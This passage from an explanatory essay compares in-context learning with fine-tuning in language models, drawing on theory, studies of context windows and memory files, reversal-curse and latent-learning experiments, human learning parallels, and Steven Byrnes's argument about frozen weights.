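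von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved a general version of this for lists of numbers. They then trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of random problems of this type, never repeating one, and found that it performed just like one step of gradient descent. Apart from trivial differences in scale, its weights matched the ones they had worked out by hand. So training can find this solution by itself. Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, proved that for one such layer, with inputs drawn from a standard bell curve, no other solution does better.

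They also showed that the layer can at best fit a straight line, even if the training problems follow curves. The example above gives the right answer only because 0.2 is the right step size for those two inputs. Replace 2→4 with 3→6, which follows the same rule, and the sum becomes 1×2 + 3×6 = 20, the implied weight is 4, and the answer for 3 is 12 instead of 6. The step size is part of the layer's fixed weights, so training can only find a value that works well on average. Networks with several layers do better because they can take repeated steps and learn to correct for the spread of the inputs.

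### Do ordinary language models learn this way?

Von Oswald and colleagues expected their result to explain only part of in-context learning. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, doubted that it explains much about real language models. The small networks were trained on the same kind of problem they were later tested on, whereas a language model is trained on ordinary text. The hand-built solution divides the step by the number of examples, and nobody has explained how a model would arrive at that number. The solution also needs key and query tables made up almost entirely of zeros. In a model the size of LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, over 99.99% of the entries would have to be zero, far more than in the real tables.

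Ordinary gradient descent adds up the errors on all the examples, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B the same eight labeled news items in ten different orders, its predictions varied.

This last objection is weaker than it looks. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, covers models that process each token using only the tokens before it, as real language models do. The mathematics then matches gradient descent on one example at a time, in which the order of the examples matters and the result may never settle on the best answer. The other objections still stand, and the survey calls the mechanism an open question.

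Some researchers doubt that models learn anything from examples in a prompt. They think the examples only help the model pick out a task it already learned in training. Results from 2022 support this view, since replacing the correct labels in a prompt with random ones often did little harm. In later experiments, however, larger models did follow deliberately switched labels. Models probably do some of both. If a company made up labels for complaints last week, those labels can't be in the model's weights, so the model must take them from the prompt, but it learned to understand complaints during training.

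Evidence also suggests that models don't always run a general algorithm, even when one exists. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites work in which language models did arithmetic with a patchwork of memorized shortcuts, and work in which superficial changes to school math problems lowered their scores. In *In-Context Learning as Implicit Policy Gradient*, Kaneko and Baldwin (2026) extend the theory of in-context learning to prompts that contain a model's earlier attempts and their scores. They show that attention can combine these much as reinforcement learning does, favoring the attempts that scored well, but again the match is exact only under simplified conditions.

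### Context as a temporary change of weights

A more recent result applies to any text and makes much weaker assumptions about attention. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove that after the context is deleted, some change to the feedforward network's weights will always reproduce the original output exactly, except in the degenerate case where attention without the context gives zero.

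Let W be the first table of weights in the feedforward network, a the attention output for a token without the context, and a + δ the output with it. In the simplest version, the smallest change that makes up for the missing context is

ΔW = (Wδ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

An example with single numbers instead of tables shows why. If W is 3 and the context raises the attention output from 2 to 4, the next step in the network receives 3 × 4 = 12. Without the context, W would have to be 6 to give the same result, since 6 × 2 = 12. So for this token, the context has the same effect as adding 3 to the weight. In a real network, ΔW is a large but simple table, made by multiplying one column of numbers by one row. Engineers use changes of the same form to edit individual facts in a model.

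Experiments support the theorem. In a ten-layer transformer trained on simple numerical problems, the version with the context and the version with altered weights agreed to about one part in a million. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extended the proof to more positions in the text and more realistic layers, but they also tested it only on simple numerical problems.

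The model never actually makes this weight change during in-context learning. Dherin and colleagues call the change implicit because the hardware only runs the ordinary computation. The change also differs from token to token. If another token's attention output goes from 1 to 4, the weight would have to rise from 3 to 12, so no single new weight setting can replace the context in general. Dherin and colleagues did find one setting that came close for many inputs, but only in a one-layer network.

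The theorem also holds for any prompt and even for an untrained network with random weights, which can't learn anything useful from its context. So it doesn't explain why context improves answers. That explanation relies on an experiment, also in small networks, in which the implicit changes pointed in nearly the same direction as the changes from real training on the same examples. The important difference from the brain is still how long the change lasts, since an implicit weight change ends when the text leaves the context window, while a strengthened synapse lasts beyond the experience that strengthened it.

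### How much fits, and what happens as the window fills

In-context learning avoids the catastrophic forgetting that training can cause, as long as the earlier text remains in the context, because a new example adds keys and values without overwriting the old ones. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning can Perform Continual Learning Like Humans*, gave language models several artificial tasks one after another in the same context. Some models retained the earlier tasks best when practice on them was moderately spaced, which also helps people remember.

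The leading models of late 2026 can take in about a million tokens. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that figure for Anthropic's newest public model, released in November. GPT-6 Astra's limit is 1,050,000, and Google Cloud's *Long context* describes a million as standard for Gemini. The older Gemini 1.5 Pro could take in twice that, so context windows at the leading companies have not kept growing.

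Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that the model's answers and reasoning count toward the limit, as do images and tool results, which leaves less space for other material. The limit can also depend on the product. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists 500,000 tokens for Claude Fable 5, half of what the company offers developers for the same model. OpenAI doubles its input price for the whole request when the input exceeds 272,000 tokens.

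Companies disagree about how well models use a full context window. Google Cloud advertises "near-perfect retrieval" of above 99%. Anthropic warns of "context rot", a fall in accuracy and recall as the number of tokens grows, and advises customers to choose carefully what they include. Both may be right about different tasks, since finding one distinctive sentence is easier than telling similar passages apart or combining facts from many places.

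Independent figures are sparse and somewhat old. *Did Claude's 1M Context Window Defeat Context Rot?*, a study guide, cites a 2025 study by the company Chroma in which performance dropped sharply beyond 100,000 to 200,000 tokens, and reports that the Claude 4.6 models held up much better. *Claude's 1M Context Window Is GA at Standard Pricing* reports that this generation scored 78.3% at a million tokens on MRCR v2, a test of finding the right details in long text. Models have improved a great deal since then, so newer ones probably score higher. But Anthropic's current documentation, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.1, still contains the warning.

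### Summaries, searches, notes and skill files

When the material doesn't fit, or has to last beyond one session, the software around the model must decide what to keep.

| Method | What persists | For whom | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer window | The exact text, until the session ends | The user in that session | Everything at the end of the session; some accuracy as the window fills |
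| Summary | A short account of the earlier work | The same session, or a later one that starts from the summary | Exact wording, and any detail or reason the summary leaves out |
| Retrieval | Whole documents, until someone deletes them | Everyone whose software can search them | For the task at hand, whatever the search misses |
| Memory file | Short notes that the software loads in every session | One user, or everyone on a project | Whatever never made it into the notes |
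| Skill file | Instructions, and sometimes scripts, for one kind of task | Anyone who has a copy | Most of the experience behind the instructions |

Anthropic's main recommendation for long conversations is compaction, in which its software replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary that the model writes. The software can also clear old tool results. Each compaction can lose information. *Claude's 1M Context Window Is GA at Standard Pricing* reports that a project's standing instructions get weaker after repeated compactions unless the software reinserts them, and that experienced users prefer to start a fresh session. Patel's complaint that Claude Code kept undoing an improvement fits this pattern.

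Retrieval keeps the originals outside the window and brings in only the passages that seem relevant. Usually, a search program picks them. A newer approach, the recursive language model, puts the whole input in a programming environment, where the model writes small programs to search it or passes pieces of it to other copies of itself. A reader's comment on the essay *Prosaic Continual Learning* summarizes tests in which this approach improved results even on inputs short enough to fit in the window. With GPT-5, the typical cost hardly changed, but each task took several times as long.

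ChatGPT and Claude save notes about their users. Coding agents use memory files such as CLAUDE.md, a page of standing instructions that Claude Code loads when it starts work on a project. Skill files contain more detail but take up little space in the context window, because the software loads the full instructions only for tasks that need them. The freight company could write a skill file for correcting invoices and give it to every agent it runs, including agents that use a different model. People can't copy a skill as quickly, but a skill file contains only what someone managed to put into words.

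*Prosaic Continual Learning* explains that writing good notes is hard because a model has to work out what it has learned from the session that a fresh copy wouldn't know, and guess how that copy will respond to the note. Early versions of ChatGPT's memory saved many irrelevant details. Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, tended to bring up its notes in conversations where they didn't belong. The essay proposes training models to write notes by rewarding one copy according to how well later copies do with its notes, on unrelated tasks as well as similar ones. Its author had not tested the idea.

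The essay's main claim is that context and notes can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Its rough calculation assumes a model with a million-token window, half of it reserved for the current task. If the model does ten tasks a day and adds 1,000 tokens of permanent notes after each, the other half fills up in 50 days, or in 500 days if it adds only 1,000 tokens a day. By then the developer will have released a better model, which can take over the notes and shorten them. On this view, people need lasting changes in their synapses because they can hold so little in mind at once, and a model with a large enough window does not need similar changes to its weights.

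The numbers are invented, but the argument is sound about storage. A company's rules, contacts and past mistakes will often fit in half a million tokens, especially if the notes mostly point to longer documents. The argument is less convincing about skill. The freight company's engineer could write down only some of what six months on the code had taught. A model that loads half a million tokens of notes also has to combine the relevant ones correctly every time. Its accuracy falls as the text in its context window grows, and it has a limited number of computing steps for each token it produces. The engineer has much less of this combining to do each time, because learning has already changed their synapses.

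## Does a lesson in the context generalize like a lesson in the weights?

A developer could fine-tune the freight company's agent on the company's own material to give it something like the engineer's six months of practice. Researchers have compared fine-tuning models on material with putting the same material in the context window, then asking questions that the material answers only indirectly. Models do better on many of these questions when the material is in the context, although one might expect fine-tuning to produce deeper learning.

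### Facts that work in one direction

Suppose a developer fine-tunes the agent on the sentence "Corvid is the module that rounds prices twice," then tests the reverse by asking which module rounds prices twice. Anyone who can see the sentence can answer. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found that fine-tuned models often can't, and named this failure the reversal curse.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of learning in Gemini 1.5 Flash, a fast, low-cost Google model from 2024. It used Berglund's made-up celebrities, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". In the 3,600 training examples, some celebrities appeared only with the name before the description. For these, the test gave the model the description and compared the probabilities it assigned to the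 right name and three wrong ones. With the whole training set in its context, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning on the same set, it was almost never right, although random guessing would have scored 25%.

The fine-tuned model did worse than guessing because its training set also included other celebrities, whose names came after their descriptions. It had learned to finish such sentences with one of those names, whatever the description. This partly explains the score near zero, but a model that could reverse the facts would still have given the right names.

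The reversal curse probably comes from the way developers train language models. Next-word training makes the description more probable after "Daphne Barrington", but it doesn't make the name more probable after the description. When the sentence is in the context, attention can find it from either the name or the description. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) reports that models trained to fill in hidden words, using the text on both sides, can answer some reversed questions that models with ordinary next-word training get wrong. If training is the cause, the curse doesn't show that everything stored in connections, including synapses, can be recalled in only one direction.

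The syllogism test requires the model to combine two statements. Each of the 69 training examples contained a pair such as "All glon are yomp" and "All troff are glon", with invented words so that the model couldn't already know the answer. The model then had to choose among six possible statements about troff and yomp, of which "All troff are yomp" was correct. Fine-tuning brought its score somewhat above chance, but it did much better with the examples in context. The fine-tuned model may have got the easiest cases right just by linking words that occur together, which doesn't work when "all" is replaced by "some".

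Facts rarely come in isolation, so Lampinen and colleagues also built a richer test. They took real knowledge about 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the nouns, verbs and adjectives with nonsense words, and wrote 2,200 short articles with them. In-context learning had a smaller advantage over fine-tuning on this test. Fine-tuning alone let the model reverse some statements, probably because other facts pointed to the answer. For example, a model that has learned that eagles have wings can guess that they are birds even if it has only seen "birds include eagles". When the articles gave only the larger category that a category belonged to, the model struggled to make further inferences with either method. A company's code, in which many files mention the same modules, is probably closer to this test than to the list of celebrities.

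As a remedy, the researchers put the training set in a model's context, asked it to write out what followed from each document, and added these inferences to the fine-tuning data. Some inferences rephrased or reversed a single sentence, while others combined several documents. Fine-tuning on the enlarged set worked much better than fine-tuning on the original, and in many cases better than having the original in context. The original data already implied these inferences, but after training on them the model no longer had to work them out when someone asked.

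The experiments tested only Gemini models, and the nonsense words may have made in-context learning harder, since the model's scores on the celebrity test dropped when the researchers replaced the names with nonsense. A smaller Gemini model with 8 billion weights did worse on syllogisms with the material in context than after fine-tuning, so the advantage of context depends on how well the model uses it.

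### Food for a rat that isn't hungry

To explain why the same sentence might be more useful in the context than in the weights, *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) connects the reversal curse with rat experiments dating back to 1929. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it. When experimenters later put them back in the maze hungry, they ran to the food. They had learned where the food was before they needed it, which psychologists call latent learning. In some experiments, though not all, damage to the hippocampus impairs this ability.

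The researchers trained small transformers from scratch on a task in which the same thing could happen. Each of 4,096 codebooks gave a code for 40 symbols. The model saw every codebook's full definition and practiced encoding messages with it, but for some codebooks, certain symbols never appeared in the practice messages. After training, the model could recite the full definitions, including the codes for those symbols. It could also encode messages containing those symbols if the definition was in its context. Without the definition in context, its accuracy on such messages was close to zero, because it had stored the code in a form suited to reciting but not to encoding.

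They then gave a second model what they called oracle retrieval. During both training and testing, the software put at least one relevant training document back into the context, usually along with some irrelevant ones. This model did very well on the codebooks and on a similar test with reversed facts. Irrelevant documents alone didn't help, and neither did training the original model on much larger batches, so the benefit came from having relevant documents in the context. In a maze task modeled on the rat experiments, retrieval helped agents find objects that had never been their goal, but they still did far worse than with familiar goals.

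This suggests another reason for the brain to have a hippocampus, besides protecting old knowledge from new. The hippocampus could bring back an experience in detail, so that an animal can use it for a purpose it didn't have at the time. But the researchers chose which documents to retrieve, so the experiments didn't test the hardest part, which is finding the relevant ones. The freight company's software would have to search hundreds of notes and recognize that one about rounding matters for a question about refunds.

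Retrieval also depended on what the weights had already learned. In the main experiments, some training documents contained a fact together with its reversal, or a codebook's definition together with a message to encode, which gave the model practice in using its context. A model trained without these documents got only about 12% of the reversals and 6% of the codebook messages right with oracle retrieval.

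A model that reasons in writing before it answers can do some of this retrieval from its own weights by writing down what it remembers and then working with the text. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on new facts, then trained it to reason about them by rewarding correct answers. It became about as good at syllogisms as a model with all the facts in context. The skill carried over to a second set of facts that the model had learned but never practiced reasoning about. The earlier remedy, adding written-out inferences to the training data, did not improve performance on facts for which nobody had written any.

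Strict reversals, in which no chain of other facts leads to the answer, remained difficult. A model that can't produce a name from its description can still propose names and check each one against what it learned in training. This method raised the accuracy of Chaudhry and colleagues' model well above chance, but the model often checked names incorrectly and remained far less accurate than a model with the facts in context. Today's leading models reason at much greater length and may close more of this gap.

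### When the weights do better

Other comparisons favor fine-tuning. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* that many earlier results conflict because the two methods were compared unfairly. Some studies gave the two methods different numbers of examples or models of different sizes, and others stopped fine-tuning after a single pass through the data.

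For a fairer test, they invented artificial languages whose grammar produces strings of symbols. They gave 18 open models between 1 and 1,024 strings, either in context or as fine-tuning data, and used the best settings for each method. A model passed if it assigned higher probability to new grammatical strings than to similar ones with errors. On new strings from the same language, fine-tuning did better, although a few models did nearly as well in context. On strings from a different language, the two methods did equally well, and both worked only if the new language resembled the old one. Success in context also varied widely between models and depended on which symbols the language used, while fine-tuning was reliable.

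This is consistent with the reversal results because the tasks differ. Every example repeats the regularities of a grammar, and gradual weight adjustment is good at learning such regularities. Reversing a fact requires the model to use it in a new way, though training may have presented it in only one form. The amount of material also matters. When Lampinen and colleagues taught Gemini an invented procedure for rewriting mathematical expressions, a few examples worked better in context than as fine-tuning data. Adding more examples hardly helped in context but continued to improve the results of fine-tuning.

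### Colored animals on a grid

People also seem to learn in both ways, and the order of lessons affects each way differently. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *Parallel trade-offs in human cognition and neural networks*, reproduced this in neural networks, using tasks and results from earlier experiments on people.

In one of these, participants learned where colored animals belonged on a five-by-five grid. Color determined the column and the kind of animal determined the row, or the other way round, but nobody told them this. They learned 9 of the 25 combinations by trial and error, which filled one row and one column that share a square. Then they had to place the other 16. Someone who has worked out that blue means the third column and alligator means the second row can place a blue alligator without having seen one.

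In blocked practice, participants saw the whole row before the column, or the column before the row. In interleaved practice, they saw the same nine animals in random order. After blocked practice, 47 of 58 people could place the new combinations, compared with 36 of 60 after interleaved practice. Blocking plausibly helped because consecutive examples in a block differ in only one feature. If five consecutive animals are blue and all belong in the third column, the role of color is easy to see.

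Russin and colleagues first trained a transformer on the nine examples by changing its weights. It learned all nine when they were interleaved, but failed on new combinations. When the examples came in blocks, it also forgot the first block while learning the second. Interleaving therefore helps this kind of learning, as it did in Rumelhart's network.

They then trained another transformer on 12,000 versions of the task, each with its own arrangement of colors and animals, froze its weights, and put nine examples of a new version in the context. It placed unfamiliar combinations almost perfectly when the examples were blocked and, like the human participants, did worse when they were interleaved. However, all 12,000 training versions had been blocked, and the researchers found that this was why the network did better with blocked examples. The simulation shows that in-context learning can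 work better with blocked examples, but it doesn't explain why people learn better that way.

The language models GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 provide better evidence, because nobody had trained them on the task. Both placed new combinations well from nine examples in their context, and did better when the examples came in blocks. Russin and colleagues suspect that the models picked up this way of learning from ordinary writing, in which consecutive sentences tend to build on one another.

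The researchers also rotated the grid by 45 degrees, so that a change in either color or animal moved the answer both across and up or down. In-context learning then failed in their own network and in both language models. When they let their network's weights change as well, it learned the examples through those changes and did better with interleaved practice. Nobody had tested people on the rotated grid, but an earlier experiment on sorting objects into categories had found a similar pattern. People learned better from blocks when one feature decided the category, and better from interleaved practice when two features did. Both differences were modest, about half a standard deviation for the first and a third for the second.

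### The more the context explains, the less the weights learn

In Russin and colleagues' networks, the two kinds of learning also compete, because weights change in response to errors. Let p be the probability that a network gives to the right answer, and z the raw score for that answer before the softmax turns scores into probabilities. Standard training tries to reduce the loss L = −log p, whose slope is

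∂L/∂z = p − 1

so each example pushes the score up with a strength of 1 − p. Without useful context, p might be 0.1 and the push 0.9. If the context makes the answer obvious and raises p to 0.99, the push is only 0.01, which is 90 times weaker. A network that solves a problem from its context therefore stores little of the solution in its weights.

The researchers tested this by randomly blocking the network's attention to some of the examples in its context. Networks with more attention blocked did worse on new combinations and made more errors while learning. But when the researchers later removed all the context, the networks with the most blocked attention were the most accurate on the trained examples. This is a trade-off between flexibility (adapting quickly to a new problem) and retention (still having the answer later).

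People show something similar. In experiments that Russin and colleagues cite, participants learned which response went with each picture. With few pictures, they were nearly perfect after a few tries, and scalp recordings showed weaker signals of surprise at the outcomes. With more pictures, they learned more slowly but remembered the answers better later. An engineer who looks up every answer in a handbook may likewise learn less of it than a colleague who has to try first.

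The trade-off takes a different form in a deployed model. Errors don't change frozen weights, so making the task harder for the agent wouldn't help it remember. But the trade-off does matter to a developer who wants to train on the agent's past sessions. If the notes that explained each answer are still in the context during training, the weights are likely to change little. Lampinen and colleagues may have seen the same effect when they fine-tuned a model on documents that stated a fact in several ways. The model learned more when they split each document into separate sentences, perhaps because one version of a fact had been making the next too easy to predict.

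### Finding the rule or remembering the cases

The experiments on people in Russin and colleagues' paper were not designed with transformers in mind. In *Shared sensitivity to data distribution during learning in humans and transformer networks*, Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield (2026) gave people and transformers nearly the same task, with 530 people across all their experiments.

On each trial, a participant saw a picture in the middle of a ring of seven pictures and seven digits, and had to press the right digit. One picture in the ring matched the one in the middle, and the answer was always three steps clockwise from it. Nobody explained this rule, but the screen showed the correct digit after each response. A participant could discover the rule or memorize the digit that went with each picture.

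The researchers varied how often pictures repeated. The kth most common picture appeared with a frequency proportional to

1 / kᵅ

With α = 0, all 150 training trials had a different picture in the middle. With α = 4, one picture appeared in the middle in 139 trials and two others in the remaining 11. Participants then took two tests without feedback. The first used new pictures, so only the rule could help. The second showed a familiar picture in the middle but not in the ring, which meant participants could use only their memory of the training trials. Participants who guessed would score about 10% on either test.

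| Training | People: new pictures | People: from memory | Transformers: new pictures | Transformers: from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pictures different (α = 0) | 86% | 7% | About 100% | About 10% |
| Nearly all the same (α = 4) | 17% | 97% | About 10% | Nearly 100% |

In both people and transformers, the strategy changed at around α = 1. The two groups of people did about equally well by the end of training but generalized differently. When a familiar picture appeared in a ring that pointed to a new digit, people who had trained on varied pictures tended to follow the rule, while those who had trained on repeated pictures tended to answer from memory.

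The memory scores are less impressive than they look because the test repeated pictures as often as the training had. With α = 4, someone who had memorized one picture and its digit would score over 90%, whereas with α = 0, a participant would have to memorize 150 pairs after seeing each once. So part of the trade-off comes from what each group had a chance to learn.

When half the training trials used varied pictures and half used repeated ones, in random order, 17 of 50 people and 31 of 50 transformers did well on both tests. Both people and transformers can therefore learn the rule and still remember the cases, provided that the training contains enough of each kind of trial.

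The order of training affected people and transformers differently. People who saw the varied pictures first and the repeated ones later did better on new pictures than people who saw them in the reverse order, and they remembered the repeated pictures just as well. Starting with repetition made the rule harder for people to find. Neither order helped the transformers. They forgot the first strategy while learning the second, a failure called catastrophic forgetting, although many had learned both when the trials were mixed.

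In a further experiment, 40 participants used a mouse to move a small clear window over a blurred screen, which gave some idea of how they solved the task. Those who had learned the rule typically looked for the matching picture and then moved to the digit three steps on. The transformers also linked pictures to digits and searched for the match, using two attention heads that worked much like the induction heads in language models. But they linked all seven pictures to their digits at once, while people linked only the one they needed.

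"In-context learning" is a slightly misleading name for what the participants did. They used the ring to answer questions about new pictures, but the three-step rule wasn't in the ring. They had worked it out over 150 trials and still knew it when the feedback stopped, so their brains must have stored it. The transformers had likewise stored the rule in their weights, and they took the particular digit from the context. The experiment provides little evidence about whether a frozen model could discover such a rule by itself.

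### From small networks to large models and brains

The transformers in this comparison were tiny, with two attention layers and 16 numbers to represent each token. The mix of examples had similar effects on what people and transformers learned, but the transformers learned far more slowly. Each trained on 640,000 examples (5,000 steps with batches of 128), while each person had 150 trials. Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield found the same trade-off in networks with up to ten layers, but warn that scale and earlier training could change it.

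According to *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, researchers spent years studying catastrophic forgetting in networks of a few layers, but large pretrained models later turned out to forget much less. The transformers' failure to benefit from an orderly sequence of lessons could also shrink with model size. There is more evidence for the reversal curse, which appeared in both small networks and two generations of Gemini, and for the ability to combine features in context, which GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had without special training. But even these Gemini, GPT and Llama models are old or lightweight by the standards of late 2026, so the size of each effect in a current frontier model is unknown.

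Similar scores are weak evidence that brains and models use similar mechanisms, as Pesnot Lerousseau and Summerfield acknowledge. They also point out that other kinds of network can learn in context under some conditions. Their study tested people right after training, so it can't show how long either kind of learning lasts. None of the Gemini experiments included people, so we don't know how well a person would do on a hundred reversed facts learned weeks earlier.

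In these experiments, training determined what a model could learn from its context. Small transformers used retrieved documents poorly unless they had practiced with similar ones in training, and Russin and colleagues' network learned new grids in context only after training on 12,000 others. That practice didn't help with the rotated grid, but the network could still learn the examples by changing its weights. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 also failed on the rotated grid, and they couldn't learn it that way because their weights were frozen.

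## Can a model master an unfamiliar field from its context alone?

Placing colored animals on a grid takes one or two new ideas, but someone who retrains as an engineer has to absorb hundreds, many of which make sense only to someone who has understood the earlier ones. In March 2026 the researcher Steven Byrnes argued that a model with frozen weights can't do this, however long its context window. His claim was that people have a way of learning that text in a context window can't replace, not that language models are stupid or could never lead to superintelligence.

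### Copying a learner

Byrnes's examples of real learning include the deep Q network, a 2013 program that learned Atari games by trial and error, and AlphaZero, a 2017 program that learned board games by playing against itself. Each starts with random weights and changes them by a rule as it gains experience. The longer such a program runs, the better it plays, and it can find strategies nobody has shown it. Byrnes thinks the brain learns in broadly the same way. Twenty years of work can turn a 15-year-old into a world expert, and he argues that no set of notes could replace those years, just as no text could make GPT-2, a 2019 model, perform like GPT-5.

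Suppose a transformer is trained to predict the next move of a deep Q network as that network learns the game Breakout over a million steps. Its developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it play by making the moves it predicts. The Q network would keep improving for another 10 million moves, beyond anything in the transformer's training data, but Byrnes thinks the transformer wouldn't. The Q network improves because a rule keeps changing its weights. The transformer's weights are fixed, so it would have to carry out that whole process, with millions of changes to another network's weights, in the temporary numbers that pass between its layers.

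An ideal imitator could master an unfamiliar field from context alone. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible computer program, would eventually find the learning algorithm of the network it was imitating and run it, but no real computer can do this. Training a transformer searches only the computations a transformer can perform and settles on the closest match. Byrnes concludes that the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out, updating the weights.

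Byrnes applies the same reasoning to people. A language model can imitate Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, because its training data contains plenty of writing about the subject. But Byrnes thinks it can't imitate the month of learning itself, at least not in a way that would carry over to a field missing from its training data. Today's leading models learn from rewards as well as imitation, but Byrnes makes the same claim about them because their weights are also fixed once training ends.

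A reader of Byrnes's argument offered counterexamples from papers in which researchers tried to train transformers to imitate a learning process. Byrnes replied that none of the papers he had read showed a transformer outperforming the process it was trained to imitate. Someone who watches a friend take 20 tries to beat an opponent in a video game may win in two, but only by copying the friend's strategy. A fairer test would cut off the training data while the original learner was still improving, then check whether the transformer went on to overtake it. The reader conceded that one graph in the papers didn't show what it had seemed to show.

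Another reader trained a small recurrent network, which updates a stored state at every step, to imitate a method of choosing between slot machines. Its training data covered 50 steps, but it kept learning successfully up to step 100. This shows that a learning rule can keep working beyond the length of its training data while the weights stay fixed. But this method needs only a count and an average for each machine, which is far less to keep track of than a network that is learning Breakout.

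### A textbook and a fixed number of layers

In a thought experiment, Byrnes considers a language model whose training data contains nothing about linear algebra (the mathematics of vectors and matrices) or anything derived from it. Its developers put several linear algebra textbooks in its context window and ask hard questions that the books don't answer directly. Byrnes predicts that the model would fail.

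His reason is serial depth, the number of computing steps that must follow one another, each using the result of the last. Write h(t, ℓ) for the list of numbers that a transformer holds for token t after layer ℓ. Then

h(t, ℓ) = f(h(1, ℓ−1), …, h(t, ℓ−1))

where the function f depends on the layer's fixed weights. Each layer can use only what the layer below it has produced, for this token and the earlier ones. A result that appears at layer 7 for token 12 is therefore out of reach of layer 4 for token 72. In a model with L layers, reading allows at most L steps in a row, whether the context holds ten tokens or a million. A longer textbook gives the model more to process side by side, but no more steps in sequence.

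Learning linear algebra seems to take many steps in sequence. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix stretches without turning. The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the vector (1, 1) into (3, 3), so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. To follow this, a reader must know how to multiply a vector by a matrix, which requires some idea of what vectors and matrices are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has 100 layers and needs 10 of them to make sense of each new idea from the ones before it. A chain of ten ideas would use all its layers and leave none for the question. A model trained on thousands of passages about eigenvectors can recognize the word in its first few layers and use the rest to solve the problem.

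A person with the same textbooks would also find them unreadable at first. But over weeks of study her synapses would change, and sentences that had meant nothing to her would become easy to understand. She might also take notes, though Byrnes thinks they would matter less. If she could send them back to herself on the first day, they would be like another textbook, and she would still need weeks to understand them. He also expects that the model still couldn't master the subject if it were given the notebooks of Arthur Cayley and Hermann Grassmann, who helped invent it in the 1800s.

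### Can a model write its way out?

The main reply to Byrnes is that models write as well as read. When a model writes a token, the result from its last layer becomes the input to its first layer for the next token. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can therefore take up to T × L steps in a row. With 100 layers and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, that is up to 100,000 steps. This is a large part of why current models write out their reasoning before they answer.

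However, only the token gets back to the first layer. If the model chooses from 100,000 possible tokens, each carries at most about 17 bits, while the lists of numbers inside the model are thousands of entries long. The software keeps what the upper layers worked out, but only the upper layers can use it for later tokens.

The researcher who made this reply thinks a whole paragraph could carry enough information. The model might work out what a matrix is and write a short explanation for itself. Its early layers would process this text, and the keys and values stored at the explanation's final period might represent the new concept well enough for later tokens to look it up. These stored values would then function much like new weights. Dherin and colleagues' theorem, in which context acts on each token like a temporary weight change, gives this idea some mathematical support, though it doesn't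 show that the change would be useful.

Byrnes answered that a good textbook already contains that kind of explanation. Anything the model writes is added to the end of the textbook, and the model has to read it with the same weights and the same number of layers. If it couldn't understand the textbook, it can't understand its own additions, and it probably couldn't have written anything helpful.

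The other researcher agreed that models were bad at this but expected training to help. Reinforcement learning could train a model to write explanations that suit its own early layers, including analogies that no human author would choose, and to detect when an explanation isn't working and try another. The process might be messy and slow, as the human invention of linear algebra was.

The same researcher argued that much valuable work needs few new concepts. AI research, for example, can still do a lot with mature ideas from statistics, computer science and machine learning. Byrnes himself believes that a person who had spent a century reading 2 billion lines of code, day and night, could do eight-hour programming tasks without learning anything new. If so, frozen models could take over a lot of skilled work even if Byrnes is right about learning.

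The limit on steps in a single pass is a mathematical fact. Byrnes also accepts that a model writing in its context could in principle carry out any computation by following the instructions of a simple computer, without understanding what the computer was doing. His argument depends on two further premises that nobody has proved. The first is that no text can explain a deep field to a model within its fixed number of layers. The ten layers per idea in the example above are a guess, and a good explanation might need only two. The second is that no practical amount of training would produce a model able to write such an explanation.

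Byrnes acknowledges that nobody has run the linear algebra experiment, and supports his prediction with indirect evidence: AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, people doing very original work report that models fall back on familiar ideas, and models struggle with unusual private code. This evidence fits his view, but it would also fit if models could learn new concepts from context, only slowly and unreliably. For example, no model has seen the freight company's billing system in training, but the system consists of prices, dates and rounding rules, so an agent that struggles with it may be missing information rather than concepts.

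One commentator who had long shared Byrnes's doubts about in-context learning reported that those doubts had made their forecasts worse. The commentator now leaned toward expecting modest additions, such as occasional fine-tuning, to be enough.

### Information and understanding

*Prosaic Continual Learning* defends context and notes as a replacement for weight updates, but its disagreement with Byrnes is smaller than that suggests. It argues that notes can give a model the right information, but predicts real gains in intelligence only when a developer trains the next model. It compares this to adults, who keep gaining knowledge and skill with experience but don't become more intelligent.

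Learning a new field is hard to place on either side of that division. A reader asked Byrnes why a database holding the contents of 1,000 textbooks wouldn't count as learning. Byrnes replied by imagining Grog, who lives in 30,000 BC and has to use the database to invent a cheaper lidar, a device that measures distance with laser pulses. An engineer could use the entry on the maximum safe energy for a reflected pulse, but Grog doesn't know what a laser is. The reader objected that language models, unlike Grog, already understand lasers. Byrnes agreed, but said a model would be in Grog's position with a science that nobody has invented yet.

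The essay's answer to this would be to wait for the next release. If people write about the new science, the next model will learn the concepts in its weights by training on what they wrote. One reader recommends publishing all one's notes and documentation online so that future models can learn from them. If a company needs its agent to follow new rules, giving it notes until the next model is trained may well be enough.

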